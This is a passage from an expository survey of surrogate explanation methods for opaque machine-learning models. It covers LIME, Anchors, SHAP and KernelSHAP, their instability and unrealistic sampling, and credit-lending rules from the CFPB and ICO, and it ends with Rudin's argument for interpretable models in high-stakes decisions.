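5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using at most $K$ parts. LIME chooses the parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen parts by least squares.

The result is a short list of words or image patches, each with a weight. The weight is positive if the word or patch pushed the model towards its answer and negative if it pushed the model away from it.

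In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $G$ is a set of readable models and $g$ is one of them. Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the list of 1s and 0s recording which parts are on. The weight of a copy is $\pi_x(z)$, which depends on a distance measure $D$ and on $\sigma$, the width of the neighbourhood. $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted mismatch between $f$ and $g$. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and in this version it is zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights in $g$ and infinite for more.

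Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes, because the network had to process each altered copy of the photo.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's explanations can't capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no single patch is responsible. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it, though the user can at least measure the mismatch on the altered copies.

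### Tests with known faults

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could read, to check whether it picked the right words. They trained decision trees and small linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, with each classifier using at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of the words the classifier had used. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize irrelevant words. Explanations could list up to ten words, so if a classifier had used only four, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%.

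The next model, whose fault was accidental, sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from explanations, whereas choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have favored the worse one.

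The best-known test of LIME used a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. They asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then asked again after showing them the same photos with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

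The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. The fault was also very easy to show, because snow fills whole patches of a photo.

### Correct in one place and wrong in another

A local explanation can be right about its own neighbourhood and misleading about the model. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs:

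$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

Near the point (1, 3), the output has a slope of 3 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$, so the best linear surrogate close to that point is $3x_1+x_2-3$. Near (3, 1), the slopes are 1 and 3, and the surrogate is $x_1+3x_2-3$.

The model's output is 3 at both points, and each surrogate gives exactly that at its own point. But neither formula shows where it stops being valid, and a reader who takes both as general statements will conclude from one that $x_1$ matters three times as much as $x_2$, and from the other the opposite. At (3, 1), the first surrogate gives 7 instead of 3.

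### Rules that state where they apply

Two years later, the same three researchers tried to fix this in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). They point out that LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a review that says "not bad". A reader may then expect "not" to be positive elsewhere, and misjudge a review that says "not good".

An anchor is an if-then rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will say positive". It makes no claim about reviews that don't meet its conditions. Let $A(z)$ be 1 if an altered copy $z$ meets the conditions and 0 if not. Two numbers describe the rule:

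$$\text{precision}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\big),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\big(A(z)=1\big)$$

Precision is how often the model gives the same answer when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. The search starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds one at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It runs the model on extra copies when two candidates are too close to rank. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that have at least 95% precision with high confidence. The precision guarantee is statistical and holds only for the invented cases, as with the leaves of a TREPAN tree.

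Ribeiro and colleagues explained three kinds of model on three tables of data on incomes, loans and rearrests of released prisoners. One anchor for a rearrest model reads "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", which shows that nobody should use the model for bail decisions. On new cases, anchors were right between 93% and 99.7% of the time, but the average anchor applied to only between 1% and 29% of cases. LIME's explanations were right between 66% and 81% of the time when a simulated user applied them to every case.

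They also asked 26 students to predict what models would do, and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. After one explanation of the income model, students shown an anchor answered 43% of the questions and got all of them right. Those shown a LIME explanation answered 89%, got 68% of those right, and took about twice as long. But after one explanation of the rearrest model, both groups were about 98% right, and after a second explanation of the income model, the LIME group was slightly more accurate.

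Anchors become unwieldy when a prediction could easily have gone the other way. The income model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions. The record contained only twelve facts, so the anchor was nearly a description of that one person.

### Dividing a prediction between its features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to a different part of LIME, its heuristic formula for weighting the altered copies. Another formula would be equally justified and would give different scores. They wanted scores that follow from stated principles, so they used the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats the features of an input as the players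 and the model's output as the earnings.

Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in a set $S$ are present, and let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds to a set of features that lacks it. The fraction weights each set so that the sum is the average of this amount over every order in which the features could be added.

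Two features can be added in two orders. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 10 with only the first, 20 with only the second and 50 with both.

| Order of arrival | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 10 | 40 |
| Second, then first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 20 and 30. The features contribute 10 and 20 on their own, and each gets half of the extra 20 that appears only when both are present.

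Lundberg and Lee required the scores to have three properties. The scores plus a baseline for "no features" must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must score zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). Building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, they showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties.

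They also asked people to divide credit in simple cases. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. The Shapley values here are 1 for each symptom, which divides the score of 2 fairly. But curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, so a reader would be wrong to take "cough: +1" to mean that curing it would lower the score by 1.

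### A surrogate that nobody reads

The formula needs the output for every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any model, estimates the values with the same machinery as LIME. It switches features on and off, runs the model, and fits a weighted linear regression

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

It drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces the distance weights with

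$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases.

In the example, this forces $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=50$. The two remaining combinations each have a weight of ½, which leaves

$$\tfrac12(10-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(20-\phi_2)^2$$

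to minimise. Substituting $\phi_2=50-\phi_1$ turns the second bracket into $\phi_1-30$. The sum is smallest when $\phi_1$ is halfway between 10 and 30, so $\phi_1$ is 20 and $\phi_2$ is 30. These are the Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the match is exact for any number of features if the regression includes every combination.

Fitting the regression with weights like LIME's gives different scores. If each missing feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the scores are 26 and 36, with a constant of −12.8. These are closer to 30 and 40, the amounts each feature adds when the other is already present. The scores depend on the choice of a quarter, though that doesn't make them wrong.

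The KernelSHAP surrogate imitates the model rather poorly. It predicts 20 for the first feature alone, where the model outputs 10, and 30 for the second alone, where the model outputs 20. This doesn't matter for its purpose, because KernelSHAP uses the regression only to calculate a score that axioms have already defined. Other researchers had estimated the same values by sampling, without fitting a surrogate at all. From Craven's work through LIME, by contrast, researchers fitted a readable model and judged it by how closely it matched the original. SHAP therefore falls between reusing ordinary predictive models as explanations and designing methods specifically to explain.

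Later versions moved further from readable surrogates. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the regression, which gives more accurate estimates when there is time to run the opaque model on only a small share of the combinations. The added terms make the surrogate harder to read, but it is used only to produce the scores.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several that use a network's gradients, all amount to fitting a linear model around one input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use around that input and in how they measure the mismatch between the linear model and the original.

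### How near is near enough?

Han and colleagues also proved that if the readable models can't express the original model exactly, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood is badly wrong in some other. An explanation can therefore be the best only for a specified neighbourhood, and LIME's users often accept the default neighbourhood.

A wide default can make the surrogate fit worst at the input it is supposed to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a network to separate two crescents of points, much as Poyiadzi and colleagues had, and fitted surrogates around 50 points where the network's predicted probability was close to 50%. Only 4.3% of the random samples fell close to the point in question, so the distant ones dominated the fit. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the point but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, so a single fidelity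 score for the neighbourhood would have hidden the problem. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by about 19 percentage points. These were hard cases, because a network's output changes fastest near 50%, but people are also likely to want explanations for such cases.

Shrinking the neighbourhood improves the fit but makes the explanation less informative about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that, without some assumption about how simple or smooth the model is, common local explanations reveal nothing about it beyond the prediction itself. It informally conjectures that only a model that is already simple can have useful local explanations for all its inputs. This would limit LIME, which was designed to explain models that aren't simple.

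### Inputs that could not exist

LIME and KernelSHAP both learn from altered inputs, many of which resemble no real case. On tabular data, LIME usually samples each feature separately, as TREPAN did, so it can also produce a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Opaque models are seldom trained on such cases, but their outputs for these cases can affect the explanation of an ordinary one.

Burger measured how often this happens in US census data. Adding random noise to five numerical features produced a physically impossible person 73% of the time, usually one with negative capital gains or losses. Most people have neither gains nor losses, so noise makes each figure negative half the time, and at least one of the two is negative three times out of four. Noise that kept the correlations between features did no better. Resampling from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible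 cases.

On a set of six features that left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler produced records of impossible people only 0.2% of the time. But a detector for unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's samples, compared with 10% of real people's records that it hadn't seen before. Surrogates fitted to LIME's samples matched the model less well on real neighbours than surrogates fitted to resampled data, and the two ranked different features first in 90% of cases. LIME's samples were also more spread out, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to unrealistic records.

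SHAP has its own version of the problem, which is what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't run with an input missing, so something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of features as the model's average over cases that share those features:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(z)\mid z_S\big]$$

For the 19-year-old, the missing job history should therefore come from other 19-year-olds. Estimating this is difficult, so KernelSHAP normally draws the missing values from the whole dataset, as if the features were independent. The regression then recovers the Shapley values exactly, but those values are based partly on predictions for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

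Unrealistic samples are sometimes more useful than realistic ones, such as when testing how a model handles strange inputs. For image anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted other pictures over everything outside the rule's patches. This produced beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies, which Inception still labelled "beagle" with over 90% confidence. The results showed that the label didn't require legs or dry land in the image.

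### Different answers on different runs

*Green LIME* (2025) identifies instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Because the altered copies are random, running LIME twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations.

In *S-LIME* (2021), short for "stabilized LIME", Zhou, Hooker and Wang ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a breast cancer model, using 1,000 altered copies each time, and kept the top five features from each run. Only three features appeared consistently. The lists varied much more for a network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. For each pair of runs, the researchers divided the number of features the two lists shared by the total number of different features in them. The top-five lists averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features score 0.25,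 so a doctor who ran LIME twice would typically see at least three of the five features change.

For images, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced the problem to the weights. Random copies of a photo with 20 patches usually have about ten switched off. With LIME's default width for images, $\sigma=0.25$, such a copy has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A copy with one patch off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, but only about two random copies in 100,000 have at most one patch off. The copies therefore have so little effect on the regression that the scores are determined mainly by a term that pulls them all towards zero. Two runs disagreed badly even with 16,384 copies each.

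They fix this by drawing copies that are already close to the original, instead of drawing distant ones and then giving them less weight. In theory this gives the same answer as LIME with far fewer copies. A developer still has to choose a neighbourhood wider than the default, because at the default width the new formula would switch off a patch in only about two copies in a million.

S-LIME keeps LIME's sampling but, each time it chooses a feature, runs a statistical test of whether a new set of copies might lead to a different choice. If so, it generates more copies. On the breast cancer model, the first four features were then the same in every run. The sepsis network needed a limit of 100,000 copies instead of 1,000, and running the model on them is the slow part. However, *BayLIME* (2020) notes that using fewer runs of the model makes the inconsistency worse. Another option is to use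 only real training cases instead of random copies. This gives the same answer every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the explanation may fit the model badly where there are few such cases.

An explanation can also be wrong even when repeated runs agree on it. Burger found that shuffling the features of the sampled people changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of explanations. The surrogates' errors on real neighbours hardly changed, so fidelity couldn't be used to decide which ranking to believe.

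### Surrogates that bend

A more flexible surrogate can follow a model that curves within the neighbourhood. Researchers have replaced LIME's linear model with small decision trees, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees that are trained like neural networks. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used a surrogate made of straight segments joined at bends, and drew their samples from a ball around the input. On five datasets, their method's typical error was 65% lower than LIME's.

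Much of that gain came from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but fits an ordinary linear surrogate, had 47% lower error than LIME. The test points also came from this kind of ball, which favours the two methods that trained on such points.

The bends help the surrogate match the model, but they don't necessarily improve the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues score each feature by adding up the coefficients of all the segments that involve it. A reader who sees only that total can't tell whether the model's output rises with the feature up to some point and then falls. Other variants go further and use a random forest as the local surrogate, although Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability.

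## How companies and regulators took up surrogate explanations

Lending was an obvious place to try surrogate explanations outside research, because neural networks could predict who would repay a loan but lenders often have to explain their decisions. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Baesens, Setiono and colleagues extracted rules from neural networks trained on three real credit-risk datasets. They wanted credit managers to be able to explain why a network had classed an applicant as a good or bad risk.

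They also turned the rules into decision tables, which set out the possible combinations of conditions and the decision for each. Suppose the rules refuse anyone with low savings who is a new customer or wants a loan for more than a year. The table would be:

| Savings | Low | Low | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan over a year | Yes | No | No | Either |
| New customer | Either | Yes | No | Either |
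| **Decision** | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Every applicant fits exactly one column of a decision table, so the manager doesn't have to check whether an earlier rule applies, as they would with a rule list. Baesens and colleagues concluded that extracted rules and decision tables were "powerful management tools". But rules that give a manager a good general idea of a network can still be wrong about the one applicant a refusal letter is about.

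### What lenders must tell people they refuse

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the rules under the Act, and its *Comment for 1002.9* explains what counts as a reason.

The standard is modest in some ways. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. These two requirements resemble the precision and recall scores that researchers use to compare a surrogate's reasons with the original model's.

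Traditional credit scoring makes this fairly easy, because each factor earns a number of points and the lender adds them up. The CFPB accepts several ways of picking the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, and another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 59:

| | Payment history | Income | Years at address | Total |
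|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 27 | 27 | 11 | 65 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant scored 10 points lower on payment history, 7 lower on years at address and 3 lower on income. Compared with all applicants, the applicant scored 12 points lower on income, 7 lower on payment history and 6 lower on years at address. The main reason for the denial is therefore payment history under the first method and income under the second, and the CFPB accepts both methods.

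For a scorecard like this, the second method gives the same answer as SHAP if SHAP fills in missing features from the records of all applicants. Each factor adds the same number of points whichever others are already present, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average across all applicants. The three values are −7, −12 and −6, which add up to −25, the applicant's total minus the average total.

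An opaque model has no separate points for each factor. A lender could fit a surrogate scorecard to the model's outputs and take the reasons for a refusal from that, but they would be acceptable only if they were also the reasons for the original model's output. If the model's refusals depend on postcode and the surrogate's depend on income, as in the earlier example, a letter that gives income as the reason is inaccurate, however high the surrogate's fidelity. The applicant may also spend a year trying to earn more, which won't change the decision.

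The lender can partly check a reason by rerunning the original model with only that factor changed. Here, raising the applicant's income would not change the decision, which would expose the error. The test is less conclusive when two factors are each enough for a refusal, because improving only one of them doesn't change the decision.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions, even if they didn't understand their own model. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that explanations produced after the fact, which would include surrogates, only approximate the model. It said lenders must therefore be able to validate these explanations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The CFPB's *Adverse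 action notification requirements* (2023) added that lenders couldn't pick reasons from its sample checklist if those weren't the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew both documents, along with more than 50 others, in a Federal Register notice on 12 May 2025 (2025). It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies, and it was also cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The Act and the official commentary still require accurate reasons, but lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit warning about approximations.

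### Surrogates as a software feature

By the late 2010s, data scientists could produce a surrogate without writing the algorithm themselves. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018), a guide to popular explanation methods, covers surrogate decision trees, LIME and Shapley values. Hall worked at H2O.ai, whose Driverless AI software for building predictive models includes all three.

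H2O's *Decision Tree Surrogate Explainer Demo* uses a model that predicts whether credit card customers will miss their next payment. H2O describes the surrogate tree as "an approximate overall flow chart of the model". According to the *MLI Overview*, users can download the tree's rules, along with "reason codes" from LIME and SHAP. Lenders use the term "reason codes" for the reasons in a refusal letter.

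H2O also changed how LIME chooses a neighbourhood. Its K-LIME method divides the data into clusters and fits a linear surrogate to each, so similar customers are explained by the same formula. *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments* explains that the software tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the number that gives the highest overall $R^2$ between the surrogates' predictions and the model's. Another option, LIME-SUP, uses the branches of the surrogate tree as neighbourhoods instead of generating altered copies of a case.

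The documentation includes a warning that applies to the whole approach. Training on the same data can produce several models that are about equally accurate but work differently inside, and *General Considerations* reminds users that the details of explanations will differ between these models. A lender that retrains its model may therefore refuse the same applicant again, but for different reasons. Both explanations could be right, since each describes a different model.

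Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard trains a global surrogate to mimic the opaque model. The documentation defines such a surrogate as "intrinsically interpretable", but the dashboard uses LightGBM, an ensemble of trees that is itself opaque. The dashboard then runs a version of SHAP designed for trees on the surrogate and shows the user the resulting scores.

This version of SHAP is fast but works only on trees. The surrogate lets the dashboard apply it to any model, but the scores then describe the surrogate. If the original model gives an applicant a 70% chance of default and the surrogate gives 62%, the scores account for the 62% and leave the other eight percentage points unexplained.

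Interpret-Community, an open-source package that extends Microsoft's InterpretML toolkit, offers four types of surrogate model, including a linear model and LightGBM, so developers who want a readable surrogate can choose one. Another of its tools selects a version of SHAP automatically. This is convenient, but the version affects what the scores mean, and users who didn't choose it may not know which meaning applies.

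### LinkedIn's exact rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), two LinkedIn employees, tried to avoid approximation. In *NN2Rules*, they converted neural networks into rules that give the same answer as the network on every input. Their method is decompositional, but unlike early decompositional methods, it can handle the ReLU units that most modern networks use. A ReLU unit outputs its total when the total is positive and zero when it is negative.

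NN2Rules takes advantage of the fact that a ReLU unit is always either zero or a plain weighted sum. Lal and Mithal's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). After some simplification, its two hidden units are

$$n_1=\max(0,\;3r+s-3),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\;r+s-1)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and $s$ is 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The network answers "ripe" when $n_1+n_2-1$ is positive. For a yellow tomato, both units are zero whatever its size, so the total is −1. For a red tomato, both units equal $s$, so the total is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and −1 if it is small. The rule is therefore "ripe if red and not small". NN2Rules works through larger networks in the same way, one layer at a time, recording which combinations of features make each unit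 follow which formula.

The method needs inputs that fall into categories, so a network has to take income as, say, low, medium or high. Lal and Mithal tested it on four public datasets, using networks with only nine hidden units. They did not report using it on any of LinkedIn's own models.

The full rule lists matched the networks perfectly but were very long. The list for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 had 12,802 rules for a positive answer. The training data contained only 1,793 different combinations of features with a positive answer, so listing those combinations would have taken about a seventh as many rules.

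Lal and Mithal therefore also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. They compared this shorter list with a simplified version of TREPAN that learned only from the training cases, without generating new ones. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the network, first on all the test cases and then on those the network got wrong.

| Data | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Short list, all cases | Short list, network's mistakes | TREPAN, all cases | TREPAN, network's mistakes |
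|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery places | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

On the nursery data, the short list has a fidelity of 98.5% but reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes. The rest were no longer reproduced after just 38 rules were removed. These figures are based on few cases, since the networks were wrong on only 1.2% of the nursery cases and 3.8% of the cars. But TREPAN's promoter trees also missed more than half of their networks' mistakes.

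Even the full list might not give a lender the right reasons. To speed up the search, NN2Rules makes every rule mention the features in a fixed order. If size comes before colour, rejecting a yellow tomato requires a rule such as "medium and yellow", even though its size makes no difference. A loan applicant given a rule like this would see an irrelevant reason alongside the real one.

### Who used the explanations

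For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to learn how companies used explanations. Most of the explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in the model, rather than to the people affected by the model's decisions.

Surrogates are better suited to helping engineers check a model than to explaining refusals to loan applicants. An engineer who sees something odd in a surrogate can test the original model, as Bastani and colleagues did with their diabetes model, and loses only a little time if the surrogate was wrong. A refused applicant can't run the lender's model and has to take the explanation on trust.

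*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* describes a tool, built by researchers from New York University and the bank Capital One, that extracts surrogate rules and displays them as a tree with one column for each feature. The team asked seven data scientists, researchers and engineers from a banking company to explore a loan-default model with the tool and summarize the model's behavior in writing. The sessions lasted between 90 minutes and two hours, and the participants thought aloud throughout.

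The researchers collected 63 questions that the participants tried to answer. The two most common kinds, with 11 questions each, were about finding rules with some property, such as high fidelity, and about how a particular feature affected the prediction. Another ten were about which features led to a given prediction. Only three were about which features went with the model's mistakes, though one participant also searched for rules with high error rates to see where the model did badly. In a separate test, 24 volunteers, mostly graduate students, answered questions about reading the display, and at least 22 of them got each question right. These results show that people with technical training can use surrogate rules, but the loan task was only a simulation.

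### The British guidance and current use

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) produced the most detailed official advice on choosing between interpretable and opaque models, working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In *Task 3*, the ICO tells organisations to use interpretable models where possible and suitable, especially when decisions rely on social or demographic data, because of the risk of discrimination. It describes credit as a field where standards largely require fully transparent models.

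The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to choose an opaque model only after considering its risks, and only if they can explain it well enough with "supplementary" tools such as surrogates, LIME and SHAP. It warns that these tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too heavily may be misleading. It suggests making fidelity the main goal and expects organisations to tell both their staff and the people affected that the tools don't give a full picture. It also recommends combining several tools, but a second tool may contradict the first and leave it unclear which is right, as the instability of LIME shows.

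The ICO also found that some banks and insurers let readable models make the decisions about customers, and trained opaque "challenger" models on the same data to compare performance and find useful features. This is close to Zhou's first goal, which uses the opaque model only to get a better readable one. The reasons a customer receives then come from the model that made the decision, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity needs checking. If a challenger's results influence actual decisions, the ICO wants the organisation to explain the challenger to the same standard.

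The guidance was still on the ICO's website in July 2026, under a notice that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 were in force. The notice did not mention any change to the advice on surrogates.

It is unclear how many companies use surrogates today, and no survey or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 settles the question. The software documentation shows that surrogates are easy to produce, but it doesn't show how often people produce them or check their fidelity before relying on them. Bhatt and colleagues' interviews are the best evidence about who uses explanations, but they took place before companies began using large language models widely and covered explanations of all kinds, not just surrogates.

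## 2018 to 2024: the case against explaining one model with another

A refused loan applicant has to take a surrogate's explanation on trust. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and others who make decisions of this kind should use self-explanatory models from the start. The argument has four premises:

1. If a readable surrogate matched the opaque model perfectly, it could take over the job, and nobody would need the opaque model.
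2. If the match isn't perfect, the surrogate is wrong about some cases, and people can't be sure which.
3. Even when the outputs match, the surrogate may reach them from different features.
4. When data consists of meaningful features, readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones, so using one costs little.

### Exact copies and approximations

The first premise is true of a surrogate that is both exact and readable, but few are both. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, for example, the tree that exactly reproduced the breast cancer forest had 2,279 leaves. The premise also doesn't apply to local surrogates. A network of ReLU units is a weighted sum within any region where the same units are on, so a linear surrogate can match it exactly there, but the developer still needs the network for inputs outside that region.

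To support the second premise, Rudin points out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This objection is strong for a defendant, who has only one case and can't tell whether it is in the 10%, but weaker for an engineer, who can test a suspicion on the original model. One of Rudin's own examples is a network that read chest X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin says a readable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

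A 10% disagreement rate can also be less serious than it sounds. Craven's lift tree disagreed with its network on about a tenth of decisions, but almost all of those were near-ties.

### A race effect in a score that may not use race

Rudin's main example of the third premise is the COMPAS reoffending score. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and that its scores may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

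An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20 and 2 at ages 40 and 60. Half the people in group A are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, but the average score is 5 in group A and 2 in group B. The best linear surrogate subtracts 0.15 points for each year of age and adds 3 points for being in group A. The 3 points reflect a real difference in average scores, but nobody's score would change if only their group changed.

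A surrogate that matched COMPAS for every possible defendant couldn't mislead in this way. If changing only a defendant's race didn't change the COMPAS score, it wouldn't change the surrogate's output either. A good match on a sample of real defendants doesn't guarantee this.

Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Described this way, ProPublica's model would still be useful as a record of how scores differ between racial groups.

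### Do readable models predict as well?

COMPAS is also an example for the fourth premise. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best possible rule list, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of COMPAS surveys ($1-0.99^{130}$) will contain at least one mistake.

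CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n}+\lambda\times(\text{number of rules in } f)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

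This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule list matched a model that was secret rather than complicated. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that people could read, and won a prize. Rudin reports that opaque models were no more accurate on the data. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because they could find and fix problems in the data.

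Earlier sections described evidence against this premise, since networks and ensembles were often clearly more accurate than single decision trees, even on tables of meaningful features. Rudin considers it unfair to judge readable models by old tree-growing programs such as CART, which dates from 1984. Additive models, like the one in the FICO contest, are also more flexible than small trees. The premise is therefore plausible for many tables of data, but a developer has to try several kinds of readable model to find out whether it holds for a given table.

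Rudin also offers a theory, without claiming to prove it, for why we should expect accurate readable models to exist. The Rashomon set of a dataset is all the models nearly as accurate as the best one. (Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts.) If very different algorithms do about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and a large set is likely to include a readable model.

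### Auditors, images and language

Only someone who controls a model can replace it. An auditor investigating another organisation's secret score can't swap it for a rule list. Rudin recognises that companies profit from secrecy and sees policy as the only solution. One proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Without such rules, an auditor may have only the score's outputs to work with, and a surrogate is one way to summarise them.

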